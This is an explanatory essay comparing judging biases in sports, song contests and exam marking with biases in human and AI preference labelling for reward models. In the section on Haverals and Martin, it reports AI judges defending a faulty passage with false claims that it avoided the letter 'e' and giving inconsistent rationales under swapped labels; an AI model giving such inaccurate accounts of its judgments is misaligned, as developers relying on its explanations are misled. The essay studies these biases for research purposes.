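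Ste-Marie and Valiquette (1996), in *Enduring memory-influenced biases in gymnastic judging*, found the same pattern a day and a week after the first viewing, so a qualifying round could influence a final. The memory is also linked to the athlete. Changing the athlete's clothes does not remove the bias, but Ste-Marie (2003), in *Memory biases in gymnastic judging*, found that it shrank significantly when a different gymnast performed the move.

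Warning the judges helped only partly, if at all. In a second experiment, Ste-Marie told fifteen judges about the bias and asked them not to let their first judgments influence their later ones. Accuracy followed the same order as before, but the differences were smaller and not significant. *Prior Processing Effects on Gymnastic Judging* (Ste-Marie and Lee, 1991), the published version, describes the influence as reduced but not eliminated, though a sample this small can hardly distinguish a small effect from none. The judges also had the extra task of saying whether they had seen each clip before, which alone may have changed how they watched. Judges who correctly noticed that a move had changed were no more accurate about it than those who did not.

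Figure skating provides evidence from real competitions. Skaters perform two programmes, and their results in the first help determine when they skate in the second. Courty, in *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares competitors who finished just above and just below a cut-off. Their skill should be almost equal, so a jump in their later marks at the cut-off suggests that knowing the earlier result influenced the judges. Courty concludes that judges rely on earlier scores despite explicit instructions not to, and that this makes the final rankings worse. Starting position can also affect marks, so such comparisons have to allow for it.

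According to Tran, Ste-Marie suggested moving judges between events during a multi-day competition. The equivalent for expert preference labels is to send a revised answer to someone who has not seen the first version. Nobody seems to have tested this on labels, but a lawyer who has just criticised a draft contract for a missing clause could well misjudge the corrected draft, and the reward model would then under-reward the correction.

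### When prior information is reasonable

It can be rational for a judge to use an athlete's reputation. Judging often demands more attention than a person has, and *Let Them Be the Judge of That*, a study of dressage, notes that the resulting mental shortcuts can be accurate as well as misleading. If a judge's view of a jump is blocked, the skater's record is evidence of how the jump probably went.

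Statistics gives the right weight for this evidence. Suppose a skater's performances vary around a known usual standard with standard deviation s, and the judge's reading of one performance has an error with standard deviation e. If both are normally distributed, the most accurate estimate of today's performance is

estimate = w × (what the judge saw) + (1 − w) × (usual standard), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

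Suppose a skater usually deserves 8.0, with s = 0.5, and today's performance looks worth 7.0 to a judge. If the judge's error is 0.5, w is 0.5 and the best estimate is 7.5. If the judge has a clear view and an error of only 0.25, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 7.2. Reputation therefore deserves more weight when the judge sees the performance less clearly. Heiniger and Mercier found that gymnastics judges make larger errors on weaker routines, so a good reputation would count most when a gymnast performs badly.

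Giving weight to reputation makes each mark more accurate on average, but it also means that an unknown skater would receive a lower mark than a well-regarded one who performed equally badly, which most sports would not accept. A weight of 50% is also right only for a single judge, and is too high for a panel. If nine judges each read the performance with an independent error of 0.5, the average of their readings has an error of only 0.17, so the best combined estimate would give reputation a weight of 10%. But if each judge has already given it 50%, it still has 50% in the panel's average, because averaging reduces the judges' independent errors but not the influence of a reputation they all know. Heiniger and Mercier consider the known biases in gymnastics reasonably small, partly because panels combine several marks, but combining marks does little to reduce this bias.

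The case for ignoring reputation is even stronger for preference labels. A reward model is trained on thousands of judgments, so it can tolerate a lot of independent error in each. A developer therefore gains more from a rater who judges only what the answer contains than from one who, when unsure, relies on a belief about which model is usually right.

### What a name does to a text

Such experiments are easy to run with texts, because a researcher can change the author's name and leave every word the same. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They chose thirty of these retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched the style. One group saw no names, a second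 saw the true authors, and a third saw the names swapped.

| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

In a Bradley–Terry model, swapping the labels shifted people's choices by 0.56 in log-odds. The swap moved the human label from one passage to the other, so the label's effect was half of that, about 0.28. For the AI judges, its effect was about 0.72.

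The original labels named Queneau, a celebrated writer, and described his passage as "written" and GPT-4's as "generated". The human participants may therefore have responded to prestige as well as to human authorship. Haverals and Martin tested this only with AI judges. The bias remained about as large when they compared "an award-winning AI" with an unnamed human, and when they used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The AI judges' bias apparently depended more on whether the author was human or AI than on the author's distinction. We don't know how much of the 13.7-point bias among people was due to Queneau's fame.

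One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. AI judges chose this faulty passage in 28.9% of trials when they knew its source, but in 63.9% when it carried a human label. People chose it less often with the human label (18.2%) than when they knew its source (38.7%), though each group had only about thirty participants. The human result resembles the skating result, where a known name raised the marks but did not significantly change the deductions. People may resist a label better when they have something definite to check. The AI judges did not resist it, and some claimed that the faulty passage had avoided the letter.

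Haverals and Martin also asked AI judges to explain their choices, and compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same two passages under true and swapped names. When a judge cited rule-following in both explanations, it used it to favour different passages 30.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% when it cited clarity in both. A developer who reads such explanations to check whether a judge is fair could easily be misled, since each one may sound sensible by itself.

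### AI judges told which model wrote a text

The names of AI models can have similar effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each write blog posts on ten topics, then judge all thirty posts with true, false or no labels showing which model wrote them. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with true labels. False labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of individual qualities by no more than 12. Thirty posts are too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

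A blog post also carries its author's style, which could influence the judge whatever the label. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using lists instead of prose. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges favored selections labelled as their own. These were recent models, so the bias has not disappeared as models have improved.

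Prestige influences AI judges in some tasks. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which the judges most preferred texts attributed to an expert, then an ordinary human, then a language model, then an unknown source.

Other evidence suggests that label effects are often small. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) collected 192,000 ratings of how far four models agreed with short statements on social and political topics. Naming a model as the source usually changed agreement little. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements described as their own, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" had a larger effect, lowering agreement by 6 points for the Chinese model DeepSeek across all topics and by 24 points on international relations. DeepSeek's agreement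 with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. These studies may conflict partly because agreeing with a political statement is different from judging quality.

### Hiding the source, and what remains visible

It is hard to hide an athlete's identity from judges who are watching the performance. *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions* (2023) notes that diving's governing body instead warns its judges about reputation bias, but the results for gymnastics and skating give little reason to expect a warning to help much. A labelling company can remove the name at almost no cost, and this is the one remedy where labelling has a clear advantage over sport.

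Removing the name matters even though it is never an input to the reward model. Suppose raters know which answers are human-written and give them the bonus of 0.28. If the reward model can distinguish human from AI writing by style, it will give the bonus to answers written in a human style. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal policy would then produce the human-sounding answer 94% of the time, up from half.

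For literature, one can object that the author is part of what readers judge. Haverals and Martin discuss a long tradition of criticism in which a text's meaning depends on who readers think wrote it and why. This is a reasonable argument about a prize for novels, but it hardly applies to a reward model, which scores the outputs of a policy. Those outputs all have the same author, so knowledge about authors can't help the model choose between them.

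Blinding should extend to anyone who checks the labels. Heiniger and Mercier warn that control scores from later reviews of gymnastics may be biased if the reviewers know who the judges were and what marks they gave. A senior doctor who checks a colleague's preference should record their own choice before seeing the colleague's.

How well blinding works depends partly on whether raters can recognise the source anyway. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple classifier with no prose to examine identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the judges did not generally favour their own selections when the labels were absent, once the analysis allowed for quality and severity. A recognisable pattern biases scores only if the judge notices it and cares about it. Ordinary readers often fail to notice such patterns. Haverals and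 Martin cite a study in which people could not distinguish AI-written poems from those of acclaimed poets, and preferred the AI's. Professional raters who read one model's answers every day may be much better at recognising them, but these experiments did not test such raters.

Fluent or confident writing is a more serious limit, because it can act like a reputation built into the text. A rater who cannot check a claim about tax law may trust an answer that sounds like an expert's, much as a judge with a blocked view trusts a champion. There is little direct evidence that raters do this. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that AI raters given vague criteria rely instead on surface features such as fluency or promotional language, and recommend concrete examples for each point on the scale. One of the AI judges that chose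 the faulty passage without checking its "e"s defended the choice by praising the passage's readability. Both examples concern AI raters, but human experts who are short of time face much the same temptation.

Developers can measure how much names and tone sway their raters. They can randomly assign raters to see the same answer with its author's real name, a false name or no name, then compare the ratings. This reveals a bias even if all the raters share it. To test tone, they can rewrite an answer to sound more or less confident, as long as someone checks that the content has not changed.

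## Position in the running order

When a judge sees a performance also influences the mark, even if the author's name is hidden. Many coaches believe that going late helps. At the 2012 Olympics, Jordyn Wieber, the reigning world champion in gymnastics, went first for the American team and failed to qualify for the individual all-around final. The coach Bela Karolyi blamed the line-up, and Slate (2012), reviewing the research of the time, agreed that late performers have an advantage. Later studies have made it less clear whether they do.

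### Why marks might rise

Judges may save their highest marks for later competitors. Rotthoff (2020), in *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics*, points out that if n gymnasts are equally likely to be the best, the first has only a 1/n chance of being the best. Execution marks stop at 10, so a judge who gives an early 9.9 leaves almost no room to score a later routine higher.

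In *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) extend this to bad performances. They argue that judges avoid both ends of the scale early on, because giving a top mark or a fail could force them to be inconsistent later. Marks should then become more extreme as a contest goes on, and rise only for those who perform well. In one experiment they describe, judges watched a single gymnastics routine and rated it bad, average or good. Of those who expected no other routines, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected seven more. Neither memory nor comparison with earlier routines can explain the difference, because there were no earlier routines. In two other experiments, students and professors graded recorded oral exams that appeared either first or fifth in a series of six. Good exams never received an A when they appeared first, but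 did 11.5% of the time when they appeared fifth. Poor exams failed 22.4% of the time when first and 30.6% when fifth.

Fading memory is a less likely cause. In 1975, Eurovision Song Contest juries switched from marking every song at the end of the show to marking each one after it was performed. If juries forgot the early songs, late songs should have had an advantage mainly under the old system. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that ratings rose with position under both systems, and suggested that judges form their impressions as they go, even when they give their marks at the end.

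Judges' standard of comparison may also change during a contest. They can compare the first performer only with an ideal, but they can compare later ones with those they have just seen. They may then pay most attention to what is new, which among skilled performers is usually a merit, so later marks may be higher. The decision scientist Dan Ariely warned that later marks might instead be lower in fields where faults stand out (Marris, 2005, *Compete last, finish first*). A baking contest may be an example. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, found that the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish in the round they taste without knowing who baked what. In an episode with ten dishes, the advantage was worth about one place.

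Finally, later performers may score higher because the crowd has warmed up. Macquarie University's *Talent show judges favour contestants who perform last* describes a dancing show in which the judges' scores rose during an episode as the audience cheered more. But better dancers also get louder cheers, and producers of such shows often save their stars for the end.

### Why the order has to be random

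When the best performers perform last, marks rise through the contest even if the judges are perfectly fair. Coaches in team gymnastics use this order, and so does figure skating in its second round, where the leaders skate last. Courty found that judges in that round are also swayed by first-round results. Slate reports that in skating results from 1994 to 2004, the last to perform had a 14% chance of winning and the first had a 3% chance. A gap like this is evidence of an order effect only if the skaters drew lots for their places.

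A draw sets the skating order in the first round. A larger follow-up by Bruine de Bruin in 2006 found that skaters who drew late places received better marks in that round and in the next. The late skaters could have been better only by chance, so the second result suggests that luck in the draw carries over, because a good mark in the first round earns a skater a late place in the second.

Studies of gymnastics disagree partly because researchers disagree about which orders were random. In *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, Rotthoff (2015) found that scores rose over the course of the 2009 World Championships, although the score of the gymnast immediately before made no difference. Gymnasts in the first session of the day, about a quarter of the field, were at a disadvantage. In 1,239 routines at the 2013 championships, later gymnasts also scored higher, but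 Rotthoff found no such effect after adjusting for the difficulty of each routine. If the order had been unrelated to ability, difficulty should have been about the same early and late, and adjusting for it should have changed little. Harder routines apparently came later in 2013, whether by chance or by design.

Rotthoff describes the starting positions at both championships as random. Joustra, Koning and Krumer doubt this, because coaches could still choose where to place their gymnasts in the qualifying round. They used only single-apparatus finals, where the rules require a draw for the starting order.

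### What the draws show

*Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) covers 862 men's and 572 women's routines from 18 major championships between 2009 and 2017. To check the draw, it compares each final's running order with the gymnasts' ranking in qualification, and finds an average correlation of zero. It then regresses execution score on starting position, and finds that each later place raised women's scores by 0.044 standard deviations, or 0.01 to 0.03 points. The estimate for men was only 0.006 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

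Joustra and colleagues suggest that the sexes may differ because women can lose marks for artistic faults, such as poor timing with the music, which gives the judges more discretion. If so, the effect should be strongest on beam and floor, where the artistry deductions apply, but the regressions pool all four women's events, so they can't test this. The difference between the sexes is also uncertain. Given the standard errors of 0.018 and 0.015, a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten.

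The result for men has held up in newer data, which includes some of the same finals. Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Start order and medal outcomes*, examined 580 appearances in men's finals from 2013 to 2024 and found no correlation between starting position and final ranking on any apparatus. On the pommel horse, gymnasts in the second half of the order won 23 medals and those in the first half won 13, a barely significant difference. With six apparatuses tested, one such result would not be surprising by chance, and on the rings the first half won more medals, 22 to 14.

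Song contests show larger effects. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) examines New Wave, a contest for young singers in which 10 to 15 expert judges raise score cards after each song, much as judges do in sport. It also covers Eurovision from 2009 to 2012, when the running order was random and the organisers published expert and public rankings separately. The table gives its results and those of Joustra and colleagues in a common unit, the standard deviation of the contest's scores or rankings.

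| Contest with a random order | Performances | Advantage of last place over first |
|---|---|---|
| Women's gymnastics finals | 572 | 0.31 |
| Men's gymnastics finals | 862 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| New Wave, expert judges | 576 | 0.61 |
| Eurovision, expert juries | 101 | 0.47 (uncertain) |
| Eurovision, viewers | 101 | 0.68 |

This unit is the spread between performers, whereas the compatriot effect was measured earlier in the spread between judges, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. One year's New Wave results were suspiciously extreme, and leaving them out lowers the New Wave figure to about 0.48. The experts at Eurovision were not significantly less affected than the public. The larger effects in singing fit the idea that judges keep marks in reserve, since Unkelbach and Memmert expect judges to do this more in longer contests and where quality is harder to determine,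 but singing differs from gymnastics in many other ways.

A random draw of the running order can show that position affects scores, but not that the judges are responsible. Late gymnasts know what score they need, and late singers may try harder after watching their rivals. Joustra and colleagues found no sign that later gymnasts attempted harder routines, though they may still have performed them better. Differences in performance can't explain the results of the exam experiments, because the recordings never changed, and they can't arise when people label finished texts.

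### What a draw does for the athlete

A draw gives every athlete the same chance of a good position, but each result still favours whoever drew well. In the beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor of Romania tied for third with Aly Raisman of the United States and lost the bronze medal on a tie-break. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last. Because their totals were equal, even a tiny effect of position could have decided the medal, although nobody can tell whether it did.

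Slate suggests drawing the order for the first round and reversing it for the second. If marks rise by the same amount with each place, this cancels the effect exactly, because each athlete's two positions add up to the same number. If only the earliest performers lose marks, as Rotthoff found in 2009, reversing the order spreads the penalty across athletes at both ends and leaves those in the middle unaffected. Organisers have shown little interest, because putting the best performers last makes better television. Eurovision gave up its draw in 2013 and let its producers set the running order.

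### Which answer comes first

In labelling, the closest equivalent of a running order within a single judgment is the order in which a rater sees the two answers being compared. AI judges can be very sensitive to this order. In the same 2023 study that tested whether AI judges favour their own answers, Zheng and colleagues showed them pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, preferred whichever answer came first in 30%, and preferred whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1 preferred the first answer in 75% of cases. Both models are old, and a judge should be less sensitive to order when one answer is clearly better.

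GPT-4's results imply that the first of two equally good answers wins about 62% of the time, a bias of 0.5 in log-odds. The next table shows what a reward model would learn from raters with that bias when it compares answers from a new model and an old one.

| True lead of the new model's answer | New answer always first | New answer always second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
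| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

If the order is fixed, the reward model attributes the whole bias to whatever distinguishes the new model's writing. Randomizing the order turns the bias into noise that shrinks the gaps only slightly. A developer then needs about 13% more labels than with unbiased raters to establish with the same confidence that an answer with a true lead of 0.5 is better. If the bias were twice as strong, the developer would need about 60% more.

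A developer who records the order can avoid most of this cost by adding a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(first) − r(second) + b))

Fitting b along with the scores separates the advantage of coming first from the quality of the answer, provided the order varies independently of which model wrote the answer. Developers using AI judges can also run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments but puts each answer first exactly half the time.

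Data from judged sports cannot be used to estimate b for human experts, because sports judges do not choose between two performances shown side by side. But a developer can measure b from ordinary labels. If the order is random and position has no effect, the first answer should win half the time. In 10,000 choices, a departure of one percentage point from that is twice the standard error.

### Where an item falls in the session

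Like judges, raters who score single answers work through a series, but their scores may not rise as they go. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024, *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*) studied a long survey that asked people to rate work tasks, for example by importance. The survey presented blocks of tasks in random order, and respondents rated tasks lower when they appeared later. Developers can't reuse a correction from figure skating, because the direction of the effect depends on the kind of rating work.

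Comparing two answers cancels any general drift in generosity, because the rater sees both at nearly the same point in the session. For single ratings, a random order for each rater turns the drift into noise, which appears to be small. Starting position explained only about 1% of the variation in women's execution scores and 3.5% of the variation in New Wave rankings. Much of that variation reflects real differences between performers, so order would explain a larger share of the raters' noise alone, but probably still a modest one. Two raters can also work through the same batch in opposite orders, which cancels a steady drift, as reversing the second round would in skating.

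Shuffling may also stop raters from treating the items as a series. In another experiment that Unkelbach and Memmert describe, football referees judged ten fouls that experts thought had about an even chance of deserving a yellow card. Referees who saw the fouls as a series in match order gave a card 36.4% of the time, while those who saw them separately in random order gave one 47.3% of the time.

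When raters answer several questions about one item, the order of the questions can also affect their answers. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer a ten-question survey about hateful comments and found that the models differ systematically from people in how much question order affects their answers. A questionnaire that works well for human raters may therefore need separate testing with AI raters.

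### Tiredness and changed conditions

Tiredness biases ratings, as well as adding noise, if it makes raters favour a particular kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over answers that comfort the user briefly and then turn to advice. The preference should be strongest for prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss. A reward model could learn this preference because both the prompt and the sympathetic tone are in the text.

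The strain could come from the preference work itself, if many of the prompts describe abuse or self-harm. It could also carry over from other jobs, since the same companies may employ people to label violent material. Strain from the prompts should shift a rater's choices within a session as the recent share of distressing prompts changes, while strain from earlier work should appear as a delayed effect of past assignments.

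This remains a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and nobody has shown that strain changes the choices of preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after allowing for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Datasets often include the time of each label, so outsiders can do part of this check, but they also need raters' identities to follow individuals through a session.

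### When the schedule follows the model

The timing of a label biases a reward model only if it correlates with some feature of the text being rated. Random scheduling prevents this, but the easiest way to organise the work often does not. A company may collect ratings of one model's answers in March and of its successor's in June, after some raters have left and the instructions have changed. It then cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the quality of the answers and how much from the timing. The same problem arises in skating when earlier results determine the starting order, because a late skater's score may reflect both ability and position.

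The same thing can happen within a single session. Suppose ratings drift upwards as they do in the contests above, and raters see all the old model's answers before any of the new model's. The new answers would then gain about 0.2 standard deviations at the rate found in women's gymnastics, or about 0.3 at the rate found in New Wave.

Scheduling questions from easy to hard also distorts the scores, though it may harm the policy less. The policy can only choose among answers to the question it is given, and if every answer to a hard question loses the same amount, the ranking of those answers doesn't change. The harm is greater if raters are tired when they reach the hard questions and judge by polish instead of checking the reasoning.

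Mixing answers from the old and new models in every rating session keeps the time of rating from depending on the model. When the two models are months apart, developers can include some of the old answers, unlabeled, in the new batch. If those answers now score 0.2 higher than before, the raters have become more lenient by that amount, and developers can subtract 0.2 from the new model's apparent gain.

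## What a performance is compared with

A rater may compare each item with the one before it, even when the order is shuffled. This is an example of reference dependence, which means judging a performance by its distance from some comparison point instead of on a fixed scale. That point might also be the rest of the field, the standings so far or, in preference labelling, the other answer in the pair.

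A mark can move away from or towards the performance used for comparison. After a brilliant dive, a decent one may get a lower mark, which is a contrast effect, or a higher mark, which is an assimilation effect. Bless and Schwarz (2010) divide theories of these effects into those in which context changes the judge's standard, which mostly predict contrast, and those in which it changes the judge's impression of the performance itself.

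Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, use a formula from the 1960s that describes contrast with a whole field:

position in the range = (performance − worst) / (best − worst)

A dive worth 7 is two-thirds of the way up the range in a field of dives worth 5 to 8, but only one-third of the way up in a field of dives worth 6 to 9.

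### The previous performance

Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics scored higher if the gymnast before them had scored well, an effect called assimilation. The correlation was 0.31 after allowing for starting position. In follow-up experiments, they changed how similar two gymnasts seemed, for example by altering their apparent nationalities. According to *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*, judges' marks moved towards the previous gymnast's when the two supposedly came from the same country and away from them when they did not.

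Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, found a similar pattern when people graded two students' exams. Graders tended towards assimilation if an earlier task had prompted them to look for similarities, and towards contrast if it had prompted them to look for differences. Assimilation was stronger overall. Mussweiler and Plessner were examiners of this dissertation, so it is not an entirely independent check.

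The Olympic result is less secure than the experiments. If weaker gymnasts perform early and stronger ones late, consecutive gymnasts will get similar scores because their abilities are similar, and adjusting for starting position may not fully correct for this. In finals where the order was drawn by lot, Joustra and colleagues found no relationship between consecutive scores. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was 0.013 lower, with a standard error of 0.028. An effect near 0.31 would have been obvious in their 1,254 routines, although gymnastics had also changed its scoring system since 2004, which may explain some of the difference.

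Field evidence since 2020 is limited, and most of it, including Joustra and colleagues' study, concerns gymnastics. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* briefly reports, without giving figures, that the 2013 World Championships showed no such effect. A student thesis by Helder also found none in women's finals.

*Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) reported a contrast effect at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics. Within rounds of eight dives, each judge's score correlated negatively with that judge's previous score in six of eight events, by −0.19 to −0.36, and there was almost no correlation in the other two. But even in a list of eight unrelated scores, the correlation between neighbours averages about −0.14, because whatever follows the highest score has to be lower. The average over Kramer's eight events was not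 much further from zero, at −0.21. The pairs also dive in the same order every round, so the 3,872 scores largely reflect just eight randomly drawn diving orders.

The best evidence of assimilation comes from exam marking. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analysed 146,727 marks that 88 qualified raters gave to English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so neighbouring essays had no reason to be alike. On a 20-point scale, an essay scored 0.59 points higher (about 13% of a standard deviation) if four of the rater's previous nine marks had been high than if only one had. The effect was smaller among experienced raters and among those who agreed more with their colleagues. Some of the effect may be drift, since a rater who became lenient for an hour would give a run of high marks even if no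 mark influenced the next.

Both effects can occur together. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* found in experiments that ratings of faces and ringtones moved towards the previous rating but away from the previous item. The absence of any effect in gymnastics could therefore mean that judges ignore the previous routine or that the two effects cancel out.

### The standings so far

Courty's work suggested that the results of the first programme influence figure skating judges' marks for the second. Mitsuhashi and Min (2017), in *Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests*, asked whether the gaps in the standings also affect marks. They proposed that judges expect a skater to do badly when the next rival above is out of reach or the next rival below is close behind, and that this expectation makes the performance look worse to them.

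Their data covered 884 performances between 2006 and 2013 by skaters in second to ninth place. The more subjective marks, such as those for choreography and interpretation, were 0.07 points lower for each extra point separating a skater from the rival above, and 0.12 points higher for each extra point of lead over the rival below. These differences are tiny, because the gaps averaged about two points and the subjective marks about 60.

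Differences in how well the skaters performed may explain the result. Technical marks also rose with the lead over the rival below, so skaters may perform better when nobody is close behind, as Mitsuhashi and Min acknowledge. A skater in fourth place who is far ahead of fifth is also probably better than one who is barely ahead. The effect of the rival above disappeared when the analysis included two rivals on each side. The study is therefore only weak evidence that judges react to the gaps.

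### Showing judges the range first

Unkelbach and Memmert argue that judges avoid extreme marks early on because they do not yet know the range of the field. If so, showing them the range first should make them less likely to avoid those marks. Fasold and colleagues tested this by asking 57 handball coaches to grade videos of 20 children, either on a dribbling course or doing simple gymnastics. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from earlier tests. Each coach saw the 20 videos in a different random order. The table gives the share of marks that were the best or worst possible grade.

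| Test | Range shown first? | First ten children | Last ten children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dribbling | No | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Dribbling | Yes | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Gymnastics | No | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Gymnastics | Yes | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Coaches who had not seen the range of performances avoided extreme grades at first, and a preview of about two minutes removed the difference between children graded early and those graded late. The percentages come from small counts, though, and the 1.3% is only two grades out of 150. In gymnastics, the early avoidance disappeared when the researchers also counted the second-best and second-worst grades.

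The preview also doubled the use of extreme grades overall. We don't know whether this made the grades more accurate, because the study counted extreme grades but did not check whether the right children received them. An alternative is to give all the marks at the end. Fasold and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which this stopped examiners from avoiding extreme grades in a short series of oral exams, but in a long series it overloads the judges' memory.

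### Ranking the field or marking on a scale

Whether reference dependence is an error depends on what the marks are for. Under figure skating's old system, judges marked from 0 to 6, and according to U.S. Figure Skating's *Scoring System* each number had a meaning, such as 4 for "good" and 5 for "very good". But the marks served only to rank the skaters, so the judge's job was to compare them. The winner was the skater whom a majority of judges placed highest. A judge who gave two skaters 5.9 and 5.2 therefore had the same influence as one who gave them 5.6 and 5.5.

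Under the points system that replaced 6.0 scoring at major figure skating events in 2004, judges are supposed to evaluate each performance on its own, so they don't have to remember everyone who skated earlier. The old system survived at some lower-level American events until June 2026. U.S. Figure Skating's *Iconic 6.0 Scoring Laid to Rest* (2026) explains that skaters at those events will now get a score they can track over time, instead of only a place. But Joe Inman, a judge at the 2002 Olympics, says in the same article that the points system is drifting back towards comparison. This is one judge's impression, but it is plausible, because judges can still remember the last skater when they score on a written scale.

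A reward model falls between these two systems. Like the old marks, its scores matter mainly for comparing answers to the same question. But the size of the gaps between scores also affects the policy, so scores that rank the answers correctly can still distort training.

### When an answer's score depends on its partner

A pairwise choice compares two answers, but the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has one score, whatever it is compared with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways people violate this assumption. They may, for instance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different quality stands out in each comparison.

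*DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a model of choice for such cases, splits an option's score into a part of its own and parts that depend on the other options present. With only two options, this becomes

score of A beside B = A's own score + B's effect on A

One well-known case is the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a better one more attractive.

Suppose a good answer deserves a score of 1.3, a middling one 1.0 and a poor one 0. Raters judge all pairs accurately, except that the middling answer gains 0.5 when it appears beside the poor one. The good answer gains nothing because it looks good anyway. The table shows what a reward model would learn from these judgments. It also shows how often the ideal policy would choose the good answer over the middling one if the original policy produced both equally often and the penalty strength is 0.1.

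| Pairs that raters see | Good answer's score | Middling answer's score | Policy chooses the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no context effect | 1.30 | 1.00 | 95% |
| All three pairs, equally often | 1.49 | 1.31 | 86% |
| Only pairs with the poor answer | 1.30 | 1.50 | 12% |

In the last row, the reward model ranks the middling answer above the good one, although no rater did. Direct comparisons between the two answers correct the order, but the gap between their scores is still too small.

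Contrast effects do this kind of damage when they depend on which other answer is in the pair. If seeing two answers together stretches every gap by the same proportion, the reward model learns larger gaps but keeps the right order, and a stronger penalty can compensate.

A developer can look for such effects by comparing win rates across all three pairings of the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the good answer's lead over the poor one, in log-odds, should equal its lead over the middling one plus the middling one's lead over the poor one. In the example, the direct lead is 1.3 and the sum is 1.8. With about 270 labels per pair, this difference of 0.5 would be twice its standard error. Ordinary datasets can't support the test for single answers because, as *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) notes, the usual procedure assumes that one label per pair is enough. The test also can't show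 whether the middling answer gained from being paired with the poor one or the good answer lost. A model like DeepHalo therefore needs further assumptions, or larger sets of options, to separate an answer's own score from the effect of its context.

### Evidence from preference data

Much of the evidence that people's preferences depend on context predates language models. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses it to argue that raters may form a preference only when asked for one, especially on ambiguous or value-laden questions. In one finding from 1971, people chose A over B when comparing them directly but rated B higher on a numerical scale. A developer who collected ratings would then train a different reward model from one who collected choices.

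*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also partly defends such labels. If a rater prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, this may be a genuine but weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. This defence works only if the labels cover a fair range of contexts, and they cover only one if raters always see the middling answer beside a poor one.

Earlier choices can also influence later ones. *Sequential effects in preference decision* reports that when people judged two items in succession, their preference for the second shifted towards their preference for the first. Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's temporary leniency, but not a preference carried over from the previous pair, such as one for short answers. Shuffling the order of the pairs turns this carried-over preference into random noise.

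AI judges are easier to test than human judges because they can repeat a judgment without remembering it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test in which an AI judge ranks answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. If the judge's ranking of A and B reverses, the third answer has influenced a comparison it should not affect. The test keeps A and B in the same positions, so a preference for whichever comes first cannot explain the reversal.

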